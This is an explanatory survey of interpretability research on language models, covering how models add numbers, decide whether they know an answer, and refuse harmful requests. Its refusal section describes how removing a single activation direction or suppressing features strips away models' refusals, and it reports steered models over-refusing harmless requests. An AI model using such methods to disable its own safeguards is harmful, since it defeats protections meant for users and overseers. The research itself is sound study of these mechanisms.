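A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to exceed its threshold on both 1+4 and 2+3. It would then also exceed the threshold on at least one of 1+3 and 2+4, which don't sum to 5. So no feature can recognise a sum in general directly from the two numbers, and the model needs an intermediate stage.

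Ameisen and colleagues tested the routes by reversing the sign of groups of features. Reversing the "ends in 6" features made the model confidently answer 98. The tens digit stayed the same, as it should if a separate route supplies it. The researchers warn against reading much into patterns in the last digit. The 8 matches the last digit of 9+9, as if the model had added 9 to itself, but reversing the "ends in 9" features produced 91, whereas 6+6 would have given 92. Reversing the size features on either number did not affect the last-digit route. These results are better evidence that the routes are separate than they are for any exact account of how the last-digit route responds to being disturbed.

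### Labelling features with 10,000 sums

The researchers used operand plots to label the features. They ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, recorded each feature's activity at the equals sign, and plotted it on a square with one number along each side. A feature for "the sum is near 92" appears as a diagonal band, because pairs with the same sum lie on a diagonal. A feature for particular last digits appears as a regular grid of points. The plot describes the feature's behaviour completely for sums in this range.

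*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) shows how much the account depends on such plots. The study used software to group and name the features in graphs for about 200 addition problems. Most of the names referred to visible text or general number contexts, such as "plus sign" and "year digits". A language model judged that only 12 of the 1,885 groups had names that described an arithmetic mechanism. The groups still scored well on standard measures of label quality, so a researcher could not have told from those scores that the labels had missed both routes.

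Ameisen and colleagues also looked beyond the single sum. Some connections between transcoder features have weights that do not change with the prompt. Among the features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums, these weights mostly link features for individual numbers to lookup-table features, and lookup-table features to features for sums. This makes the addition case more general than cases based on a few prompts, although the weights belong to the transcoder, not to Claude 3.5 Haiku itself.

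### The same feature in star tables and citations

The lookup-table feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 is also active in text that contains no written sum. In one example, a table of astronomical measurements, each row gives the start and end of an observation. The earlier observations lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the latest one began at minute 6. The feature is active where the model predicts that this observation ended at minute 45, the sum of 6 and 39.

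In another example, the model has to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year, 1995. The graph contains five features that Lindsey and colleagues recognised from ordinary sums, along with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0.

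When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The last digit changed to 8, as it should for 9 plus 9, which is good evidence that the model reuses a feature from ordinary arithmetic when predicting dates. The researchers could not explain how the model detects that a citation requires addition, or how it finds the numbers to add.

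Claude 3.5 Haiku can use a sum as an intermediate step. It correctly completes the line of code *assert (4 + 5) \* 3 ==* with 27, although its features for "4 + 5" normally promote the answer "9". In the graph, other features represent the type of expression and so indicate that a multiplication remains. When these are active, the "4 + 5" features also activate later features that use 9 as an input to the multiplication. Lindsey and colleagues think this may be a general strategy, in which the model reuses the same lookup-table features in many calculations and features for the context determine what happens to the result, though a single graph can only suggest this.

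*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* looked for similar reuse in individual neurons. The 2026 paper identified the most important neurons separately for symbolic sums, computer code and word problems, and measured how much the three sets overlapped. The overlap was greatest when each set contained about 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and declined as the sets grew. This suggests that the formats share a small core of neurons, while the other neurons matter mainly for one format.

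### The explanation the model gives

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and then briefly explain how it got the answer. It answered 95 and described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens to make 9. They also made a graph for this answer and found the same features as before, including the estimate of size, which is missing from the explanation.

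The explanation is partly right. The model does combine 6 and 9 to get the last digit, but the graph has no step for carrying a one. Although a graph can miss steps, the intervention results also fit a method that combines an estimate with a last digit. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training, in which the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but learned to do arithmetic through a separate process that gave it no access to its own method. Written reasoning can also misstate the model's computation in other tasks.

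Language models may still carry in some sums, and long numbers may well need a mechanism that two-digit sums do not. *Close enough?* (2026) summarises an account by Wen and colleagues of additions with, for example, ten digits, in which noise pushes a hidden carry signal across a digit boundary and makes the answer wrong by one.

### A collection of rules or a rotation

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied the open models Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They used activation patching to find the neurons that matter for each of the four basic arithmetic operations. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to account for most of the model's arithmetic performance.

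Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One neuron in Llama3-8B is active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it makes the model more likely to answer with a number in that range. The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule of this kind. When they switched off all the neurons for a rule, accuracy on the problems to which it applied fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy on other problems fell by less. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", in which many weak rules together favour the right number, rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers.

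The evidence that the neurons matter is strong, but the names of the rules are less certain, because the researchers drew up the list of rules by looking at neurons and counted any overlap with a rule above 60% as a match.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began with how models represent numbers. They proposed that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B place each number $a$ on a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with several circles:

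$$\text{helix}(a) = C\left[a,\; \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\; \ldots,\; \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k}\right]^{\top}$$

The matrix $C$ places the helix in the model's residual stream. Each period $T$ is the amount a number must increase to go once around the corresponding circle. The main periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100. Numbers with the same last digit share a position on the circle with period 10.

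A model could add two numbers by representing each as an angle on a circle and adding the angles. To add 36 and 59 on a circle with period 10, where each unit is 36 degrees, it would add 216 and 324 degrees. The sum is 540 degrees, a full turn plus 180, which is the position of numbers ending in 5. On a circle with period 100, each unit is 3.6 degrees, and the angles 129.6 and 212.4 add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95. An error of 10 degrees is almost three units on the period-100 circle but less than a third of a unit on the period-10 circle, which is too small to change the last digit. The period-100 circle therefore provides an estimate and the period-10 circle fixes the last digit, much as the two routes do in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

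The researchers tested the helix by running GPT-J on a problem with the wrong first number and inserting activity for the right one. At the best layer, the model's own activity raised the score of the right answer by 8.34, compared with 7.21 for the fitted helix and 6.13 for a standard statistical summary with the same number of dimensions. The helix did worse than this summary on three other tasks, including integer division, so it is probably not the models' only representation of numbers.

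In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the two numbers' helices to the final position. MLP layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the calculation that combines two helices into one. They suspect that the models use trigonometric identities such as

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\,\cos y - \sin x\,\sin y$$

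but they acknowledge that rotation could be one method among several, especially in Llama3.1-8B, where the helix for the sum has less effect.

### Two ways to add on a circle

The missing calculation matters because small networks have more than one way to add angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks only on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, but with 59 numbers instead of 12. The networks usually arranged the numbers on circles, but they did not all add them the same way.

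Some networks use the "clock" algorithm, which earlier researchers had discovered. It adds the two angles, which requires the network to multiply one number's coordinates by the other's. Other networks use what Zhong and colleagues call the "pizza" algorithm. It averages the two points on the circle and finds which slice of the circle the midpoint falls in. If $w$ is the angle between neighbouring numbers on one circle, the two algorithms give a candidate answer $c$ these scores:

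$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

$$Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

Both scores are highest for the right answer, but the pizza score also depends on the difference between the two numbers. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The same is true of 2 and 8, so the midpoint does not distinguish the two pairs even though their sums differ. A pizza network compensates by using several circles with different spacings. One such network had 32.8% accuracy with a single circle and 91.4% with three.

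Zhong and colleagues used this difference to identify the algorithms. In the network just described, which had no working attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from each isolated circle, and the clock formula explained about 75%. A network with ordinary attention behaved as the clock algorithm predicts. Small changes to a network's width or attention strength could switch it from one algorithm to the other, even with the same training data.

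This result weakens part of the case for rotation in language models. Like the clock algorithm, the pizza algorithm produces a point at the angle of the sum, though closer to the centre for some pairs of numbers. The helix for the sum, which Kantamneni and Tegmark treat as compelling evidence of the clock algorithm, therefore shows that the model computes the sum but not whether it multiplies coordinates or averages points. One possible test is whether a language model's support for the right answer weakens at particular differences between the two numbers, as the pizza formula predicts.

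Whether clock and pizza networks differ also depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after several divisions. In one pizza network examined in the paper, a neuron that responds strongly to a number also responds to numbers about four higher or lower. Groups of neurons with different spacings together identify one answer. Even at this level, networks differ, because their random starting weights determine which spacings they adopt, according to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026).

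### How the accounts fit together

Recent evidence suggests that the collection of rules and the rotation largely describe one mechanism at different levels, although the earlier *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) presents them as opposing views. The two accounts can't simply be true of different models, since Nikankin and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark both studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B.

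*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence. It identifies 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, that help compute sums. The neurons form separate clusters, each of which computes the sum for one period, such as 2, 5 or 10. A neuron that one account would describe as a rule for even sums is therefore part of the circle with period 2 on the other account.

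The model also uses these neurons to answer questions about months, weekdays and hours. To find the month six months after August, it first adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and later converts 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues tested this by copying activity between prompts. Activity from *6+8=* made the model answer "February" to other questions about months, and activity from the August question made it answer 14 to other sums. It sometimes answered 114 instead, perhaps because questions about months never require a hundreds digit. On many questions the model got wrong, such as the month twenty months after October, the same method showed that it had computed the right sum and then converted it incorrectly. Like Claude 3.5 Haiku with the journal citation, the model uses its addition mechanism where the text contains no written sum.

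Transcoder features seem to describe the same parts of the model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that single neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct show the same types of feature that Ameisen and colleagues found with transcoders, such as one for the last digit of the sum. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) started from the 28 neurons and looked for matching features in three open transcoders. Most of the relevant features corresponded to single neurons. Removing the contributions of these features cut accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%, while removing those of other features had no strong effect. The model still got some answers right, probably because other parts of it can also produce them.

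The accounts still differ on what kind of process this is. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered set of rules, which they contrast with an algorithm. The clusters in Llama-3.1-8B look more systematic, because each has a definite job and several tasks share them. Rotation alone doesn't fully describe addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, because Ameisen and colleagues also found features for sums that begin with particular digits, such as 95, and these do not fit the periodic description. They regard their high- and low-precision features as essentially versions of the calculation that Kantamneni and Tegmark describe, but they have not shown that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents numbers on a helix.

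All the open models in these comparisons tokenize a number such as 59 as a single token. Gemma-2-9B splits it into two digits, and Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that such a model needs a further step to combine them.

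## Hallucination: how a model decides whether it knows the answer

Language models sometimes present false information as fact, which researchers call hallucination. The tendency begins in initial training, when models learn to continue text plausibly. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence *Michael Batkin plays the sport of*, outside any conversation, and it continued with "Pickleball". The name is invented, but a sentence like this usually ends with a sport, so a guess is a reasonable continuation.

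Developers later train a model to act as an assistant. This stage, called finetuning, discourages guessing. When the researchers asked the same model in a conversation which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and wrote that it could not find a definitive record of him. They wanted to know what inside the model prevents the guess and why that mechanism sometimes fails.

### Michael Batkin and Michael Jordan

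The attribution graph for the start of the apology contains two competing routes. One runs through features for sports and promotes the name of a sport. The other, which is stronger, promotes the apology through a group of "can't answer" features. In other text, these features are active when an assistant questions a user's premise or says it lacks information.

The "can't answer" features receive input from features that are active in almost any conversation between a user and an assistant. Lindsey and colleagues infer that the "can't answer" features are on by default, so that the model declines unless something switches them off. "Unknown name" features increase their activity. These name features also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears, because their inputs are the fragments of the name and a general feature for first names.

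To find out what switches the default off, the researchers asked the model which sport Michael Jordan plays and traced the inputs to its "can't answer" features. Features for Jordan activate "known answer" and "known entity" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" features. The "can't answer" features were weak or inactive on this prompt, and the model answered "Basketball".

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "can't answer" feature becomes active when its total input exceeds 1. It receives 3 from the conversation format and 2 from the "unknown name" features when they are active. For Batkin, the total is 5, so the feature is active. For Jordan, the "known answer" features switch off the "unknown name" features and contribute −5, so the total is 3 − 5 = −2 and the feature stays off.

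To test this account, Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" and "known entity" features on the Batkin question, and the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they inhibited the "known answer" features on the Jordan question, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". The question asked for a one-word answer, which may be why the model did not produce a full apology.

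Most of the researchers' other interventions also supported the account, but boosting the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the Jordan question. Possibly the "known answer" features inhibit the "can't answer" features directly, and this inhibition outweighed the boost. The researchers also had to push features far beyond their original activity to get interesting effects. They conclude that the features and connections they found are only part of the mechanism.

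### The paper that Karpathy did not write

The researchers also studied an error the model made without any intervention. When they asked it to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not co-write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of their co-authors, the model replied that it could not confidently name a paper.

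The graph for Batson resembles the one for Batkin. "Unknown name" features support the "can't answer" features, and the "known answer" features are inactive. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, the model invented a paper, and the effect became stronger as they increased the activation.

Several "known answer" and "known entity" features were active on the Karpathy question, though more weakly than for Jordan. They inhibited both the "unknown name" and the "can't answer" features. In the invented numbers above, a signal half as strong as Jordan's would contribute −2.5. If it also switched off the "unknown name" features, the total would be 0.5, still below the threshold. A weak signal of familiarity can therefore be enough for the model to answer. When the researchers strongly inhibited the "known answer" and "known entity" features, the model eventually declined to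 answer.

This experiment helps explain why the model answered at all, but it does not show that the model represents the false answer as less reliable than a true one. Inhibiting the same kind of feature also disrupted the correct answer about Jordan. The activity may be weaker for Karpathy because the model lacks knowledge of his papers, or only because his name is less famous than Jordan's. Comparing Karpathy with an equally famous researcher whose papers the model names correctly would help separate these explanations.

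### Known and unknown names in Gemma and Llama

Four months before the Claude study, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues reported similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024). They replicated the main findings in Llama 3.1 8B. They used sparse autoencoders and compared many names, rather than starting from a graph of a single prompt.

They collected basketball players, films, cities and songs and asked each model to complete facts about them. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the cases in between. For each feature they calculated

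$$s^{\text{known}} = f^{\text{known}} - f^{\text{unknown}}$$

where $f^{\text{known}}$ and $f^{\text{unknown}}$ are the shares of known and unknown names on which the feature is active. A feature for unknown names has the reverse difference. They then chose the features whose worst score across the four categories was highest, which favours features that respond to familiarity in general. The best known-name feature in Gemma 2 2B is active on the film title "12 Angry Men", while the best unknown-name feature is active on the altered title "20 Angry Men".

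Boosting the unknown-name feature made the 2B model decline to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. Boosting the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, though in one example it made the model invent facts about a non-existent player. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

Agreement between the two studies is good evidence that models from different companies represent whether a name is familiar, and that strong changes to this representation can make them answer or decline. It is weaker evidence for the whole circuit, because Ferrando and colleagues did not establish that a model declines by default unless it recognizes the name, and the two sets of interventions had somewhat different effects. Boosting unknown-name features was enough to prevent an answer about a famous player in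 Gemma 2 2B but not in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Ferrando and colleagues found their features with autoencoders trained on the base version of Gemma, but the features also steered the finetuned version. The researchers suggest that finetuning connects refusal to a familiarity signal the model already had. This fits the behaviour of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which guessed Batkin's sport when the prompt was not a conversation but declined to guess when it was.

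They also found that boosting the unknown-name feature in Gemma made certain attention heads attend less to the name. These heads carry facts from a name to the position where the model writes its answer, and they attend more to known names. The Claude graphs would have missed this effect because attribution graphs freeze attention. A similar process in Claude 3.5 Haiku could be part of what Lindsey and colleagues were missing, though nobody has shown that it exists there.

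### Whether the features matter at their usual strength

Strong interventions can work through pathways that a model does not normally use. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested whether this had happened with the two Gemma features. They first confirmed that the features distinguish known from unknown names. On 800 held-out names, the known-name feature had an AUROC of 0.874 and the unknown-name feature had one of 0.745. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random example from one group above a random example from the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

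They also reproduced the steering result. On 400 questions about unknown names, the share the model declined rose from 33% to 79% when they boosted the unknown-name feature as strongly as Ferrando and colleagues had. Setting the feature to a value near the top of its natural range, only at the name's last token, raised the share by 1.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2). A value far beyond the natural range, at the same token, raised it by 12 points.

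In a further test, Che and Li paired questions about known and unknown names and copied the feature's natural value from one question to the other. The result is a fraction of the normal difference in behaviour:

$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[Y(c_0, Z_1) - Y(c_0, Z_0)\right]}{\Delta_{\text{nat}}}$$

Here $c_0$ is the question about the known name, $Z_0$ is the feature's value on that question, and $Z_1$ is its value on the question about the unknown name. $Y$ records whether the model declines, and $\Delta_{\text{nat}}$ is the normal difference in how often it declines the two kinds of question. A fraction of 1 would mean the feature accounts for the whole difference. The fraction was 0.12 for the unknown-name feature and 0.05 for the known-name feature, and neither was clearly different from zero.

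When Che and Li set a separate direction for refusing instructions to a natural value, refusals rose by 29 points, so the weak results are not simply a failure of the test. They also tested broader directions for familiarity, calculated from the average difference in activity between known and unknown names. Copying the direction's natural value transferred 0.89 of the difference in behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.27 in Gemma 2 2B. Taking away the unknown-name value removed only 0.07 of the difference in Llama, but 0.61 in Gemma. In Llama, familiarity along this direction is therefore nearly enough to change the behaviour but hardly necessary at that position, perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information.

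These findings make the general idea of a familiarity signal more credible than the claim that a particular feature controls the decision. They also make the strong interventions in Claude 3.5 Haiku harder to interpret. A more informative test would copy the values of the "known answer" features from the Jordan question to the Batkin question without amplifying them.

### Models that do not decline by default

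Later papers sometimes describe the Claude mechanism in terms that apply to language models generally. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, summarises it as a default refusal circuit "inside an LLM" that known-entity features suppress. But some models can tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones and still almost never decline to answer.

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, studied four Polish language models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. He asked them about famous, obscure and invented people and places, and measured how concentrated their internal activity was before they answered. This measure distinguished famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 at every model size. Yet in 2,520 answers about athletes, two-thirds of whom were obscure or invented, the models declined twice and hedged once. The models have an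 internal signal of familiarity, but they have little or no default tendency to decline that this signal could override.

Behavioural tests also show that models differ widely in how readily they decline to answer. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) asked a panel of models about people and found that some declined often, while others always produced a confident biography. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% of the entities correctly, but the Llama model hallucinated on 30% and the Gemma model on about 59%. They declined the rest, which was about 31% for the Llama model and less than 3% for the Gemma model. How often a model hallucinates therefore depends heavily on how readily it declines, as well as on how much it knows.

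Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined ten newer models, including versions of Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Ministral 3. They compared the strongest score for any token that would begin an answer with the strongest score for any token that would begin an admission of ignorance:

$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{abstain}}$$

The model tends to answer when $\Delta$ is positive. Each attention head and MLP layer adds to these scores, so the researchers could measure how much each one pushed the model towards answering. This push grew through the first 80% of the layers, even on questions the models went on to decline. The components that pushed towards declining acted mostly in later layers and were often too weak to reverse it. On average, the models still leaned towards answering 27% of unanswerable questions.

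This looks like the opposite of declining by default, but the two accounts may describe different things. Nguyen and colleagues used questions that have no definite answer or whose supporting text is missing, so recognising a name rarely mattered. Their models also leaned towards declining 32% of answerable questions, which would be surprising if they answered by default. The results suggest that name recognition is only one influence on whether a model answers.

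### Familiar names and false facts

None of these studies directly measures what share of hallucinations the Claude mechanism causes. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) come closest in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* They gave 12,293 factual sentences to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to complete, then sorted the errors by how much the answer depended on the subject's name. A model might complete *Barack Obama was born in the city of* with "Chicago" because it has learned a strong association between Obama and Chicago.

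To classify an error, the researchers blocked attention to the name and measured how much the predicted answer changed. If it changed more than the average for correct answers, they called the error associated. By this standard, 1,406 of the Llama model's 8,787 errors (16%) were associated, as were 14% of the Mistral model's. These percentages are probably low, because many correct answers would also fall below that average.

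Associated errors make up a much larger share of the errors for popular subjects. For the least popular subjects, 94% of the Llama model's completions were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. For the most popular, 34% were unassociated and 14% associated, so about 29% of the errors were associated. The Karpathy answer resembles an associated error, since the model apparently drew on his connection with deep learning. But the categories do not depend on "known answer" features, and the task was to complete text, not to decide whether to answer, so the percentages are at best a rough guide to how common errors like the Karpathy one are.

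The researchers then tested whether existing methods could detect each kind of error from a model's internal activity. The table lists their results alongside other scores. Small differences between rows mean little because the studies used different questions and methods.

| Study | Models | What the score distinguishes | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Che and Li | Gemma 2 2B | Known and unknown names, using one feature | 0.75 and 0.87 |
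| Brzezinka | Bielik, 1.5B to 11B | Famous and invented names | 0.95 to 1.00 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Ten models, 3B to 14B | Answerable and unanswerable questions | 0.64 to 0.91 |
| Cheang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Correct answers and unassociated errors | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| Cheang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Correct answers and associated errors | 0.48 to 0.69 |
| Ferrando and colleagues | Gemma 2B | Correct and wrong answers, leaving out refusals | 0.73 |

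Ferrando and colleagues' score comes from a separate feature, which they found by comparing right and wrong answers. This feature is active in ordinary text about undisclosed or uncertain information. It predicts errors moderately well, but the model can still answer a question wrong when a name in it activates the known-name feature.

The same difficulty arises in training. Cheang and colleagues trained a model to decline questions it had got wrong and answer those it had got right. On test questions, it declined 82% of those that led to unassociated errors but only 33% of those that led to associated errors.

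Brzezinka's results show that a model can recognize a name without being able to describe the person reliably. Even the smallest Bielik model distinguished famous from invented names almost perfectly, but it described none of the 42 famous athletes correctly all five times it was asked. The larger models did so for 2, 10 and 19 athletes. The strict scoring counted some cut-off answers as wrong, but the small models also often identified an athlete correctly and then invented an achievement, such as a world championship title for the footballer Robert Lewandowski. For famous athletes, internal signals did not consistently distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Comparing five answers to the same question worked better in most cases, with an AUROC of up to 0.87.

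However, *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found that models hallucinated less often when a question involved a very famous person. It had GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models choose between two scientists at different reasoning settings. When at least one candidate was among the most famous 1%, GPT's hallucination rate at its high setting was 5.1%, compared with 10.9% otherwise. The rate was also lower in the other seven settings. A model probably knows more true facts about famous people, which can outweigh the risk that it answers too readily. The study examined only the models' answers, so it does not show whether the reasoning models have "known answer" features.

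The Claude case best explains errors in which a model recognises a name, lacks the particular fact and answers anyway. It explains why the model did not decline, but not why it gave a particular false answer, which depends on other associations. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* also tracks errors that models make even though they answer both underlying questions correctly when asked separately. Missing knowledge cannot explain these errors, so a better signal of ignorance would not prevent them.

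The case also does not explain false beliefs that a model has learned from its training data, or wrong answers caused by misleading text in the prompt. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) distinguishes both from hallucinations caused by a lack of knowledge, and adds a fourth kind caused by unstable inference. *HalluSAE* (2026) links some features to errors where a model substitutes a wrong number, and others to errors where it confuses one entity with another. A model can make any of these mistakes about a subject it knows well, and its "known answer" features could still be working as Lindsey and colleagues describe.

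## Refusal: from recognising harm to declining

Developers train chat models to decline requests that could lead to harm. The model must recognise the harm, which can take a step of inference, and then refuse instead of answering. Lindsey and colleagues traced both parts in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers working with open models had already found that a simple change to a model's internal activity can switch refusal on or off. They have since disagreed about how many different changes have this effect, and about whether such a change alters what the model treats as harmful or only how it responds.

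### An advertisement for bleach and ammonia

Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce chloramine, a toxic gas, when mixed. It writes an advertisement for either substance alone, so neither word is enough to cause the refusal. Because the model usually begins a refusal with "I apologize", Lindsey and colleagues traced the graph back from the word "I".

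In the graph, features for bleach, ammonia and cleaning activate features for the dangers of mixing household chemicals. These feed "harmful request" features, which also depend on features for a conversation between a user and an assistant. The "harmful request" features activate features for an assistant refusing, and those activate features for saying "I" in a refusal. The researchers describe the boundaries between the last three groups as fuzzy. The graph also contains features for warning the user, which the assistant and refusal features inhibit.

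The researchers then suppressed three of these groups, one at a time, and recorded the model's most likely response. When they suppressed the danger features, the refusal and warning features became less active and the model wrote the advertisement. It eventually added a warning, because "bleach" and "ammonia" now appeared in its own response, where the researchers had not suppressed any features. When they suppressed the "harmful request" features, the model no longer refused immediately, but its text read more like a public safety announcement than an advertisement. When they suppressed the conversation features, the model opened with a warning never to mix bleach and ammonia.

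The safety announcement is the most informative of these results. It suggests that the model represents facts about the gas separately from the harmfulness of the request, since suppressing the "harmful request" features should otherwise have produced an ordinary advertisement. The immediate warning is consistent with the inhibition in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that training pushed the model so strongly towards a standard refusal that it now suppresses an appropriate warning. The evidence comes from one prompt and one response per experiment, with the features set to minus two or three times their normal activity. It shows in some detail that the mechanism exists in this case.

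### From one prompt to two hundred

To look beyond the advertisement example, the researchers used weights that estimate how much one transcoder feature typically contributes to another across prompts, as they had for addition. They started from a general "harmful request" feature and followed its strongest connections backwards to features for particular harmful topics, such as assassination, blackmail and criminals, which are not specific to conversations. They also followed the connections forwards and found refusal features in later layers.

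"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" also presents an analysis of attribution graphs for 200 varied harmful requests from Sorry-Bench, a public test set, with features ranked by their average influence. Several dozen features were consistently influential when the model refused, and the prompt-independent weights connected them strongly to one another. Two different searches therefore led to much the same part of the model. Because the requests came from an existing collection, this is better evidence that the mechanism is common in Claude 3.5 Haiku than most of the other cases offer. But an average over 200 graphs does not show how many of them contain the whole chain.

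Features for particular harms are active mostly in text like that used in pretraining (the initial training on general text), while the "harmful request" features are active mostly in conversations where a user asks for something harmful. Lindsey and colleagues also found very few refusal features in dictionaries trained only on pretraining text. A dictionary is the set of features that a tool such as a transcoder learns. They propose that the model learns about many separate dangers in pretraining, and that finetuning then combines this knowledge into a general response to harmful requests.

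The evidence from the dictionaries is weaker than it appears because a dictionary can learn only features that are active in its training text. General text contains few assistants declining requests, so a dictionary trained on it would contain few refusal features even if the model had acquired them early. Comparing a model before and after finetuning is a better test. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) reports that harmfulness can already be read from the activity of base models, which have had only pretraining. Later training mainly strengthens the writing of refusals and does little to improve the recognition of harm.

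This supports the order Lindsey and colleagues propose, in which knowledge of harm comes first and refusal later. It does not show whether finetuning creates the general concept of a harmful request, since a classifier could combine separate signals, such as those for blackmail and poison, that the base model itself never combines.

### One direction in thirteen models

Nine months before the Claude study, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported a much simpler mechanism in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. For each model, they calculated the average difference in the residual stream between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at each of the special tokens that follow the user's instruction. They then used separate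 examples to choose the vector that controlled refusal best. Adding this vector to the model's activity made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing the activity's component along it made them refuse far fewer of 100 harmful ones. Scores on most general tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, so the effect was fairly specific.

The researchers call their result an existence proof of such a direction and say the direction's meaning is unclear. They named it for its effect, but it could represent "harm" or "danger". The method cannot separate these concepts from refusal, because the two sets of instructions differ both in how harmful they are and in whether the model refuses them.

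Some of the resulting refusals mention harm. With the vector added, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. In an earlier study, *Refusal mechanisms*, Arditi and Obeso (2023) copied the output of six attention heads into Llama 2 7B's processing of a request for a pie recipe, and the model replied that it could not explain how to make food that can cause harm. The models may have come to represent yoga and pies as harmful, or they may only have been pushed to refuse and then cited harm because refusals in training data usually do.

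Lindsey and colleagues lean towards the view that the directions in earlier work correspond to a general representation of harm rather than to refusal itself. They also allow for another explanation, that Claude 3.5 Haiku has had stronger safety training, so researchers have to intervene at an earlier stage to prevent a refusal.

### Why several directions can work

If a single direction governs refusal, other directions should have little effect unless they point much the same way. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for whole regions in which every direction controls refusal. They describe such a region as a cone:

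$$\left\{\lambda_1 \mathbf{b}_1 + \lambda_2 \mathbf{b}_2 + \cdots + \lambda_n \mathbf{b}_n \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\right\}$$

The vectors $\mathbf{b}_i$ are perpendicular to one another, and each $\lambda_i$ sets how much of one vector to include. Adding any such mixture should strengthen refusal, and removing it should weaken refusal. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Lindsey and colleagues cite this result in support of their own finding that the influential refusal features in Claude 3.5 Haiku fall loosely into several groups by meaning. They take this grouping as a sign of something more complicated than a single yes-or-no classifier.

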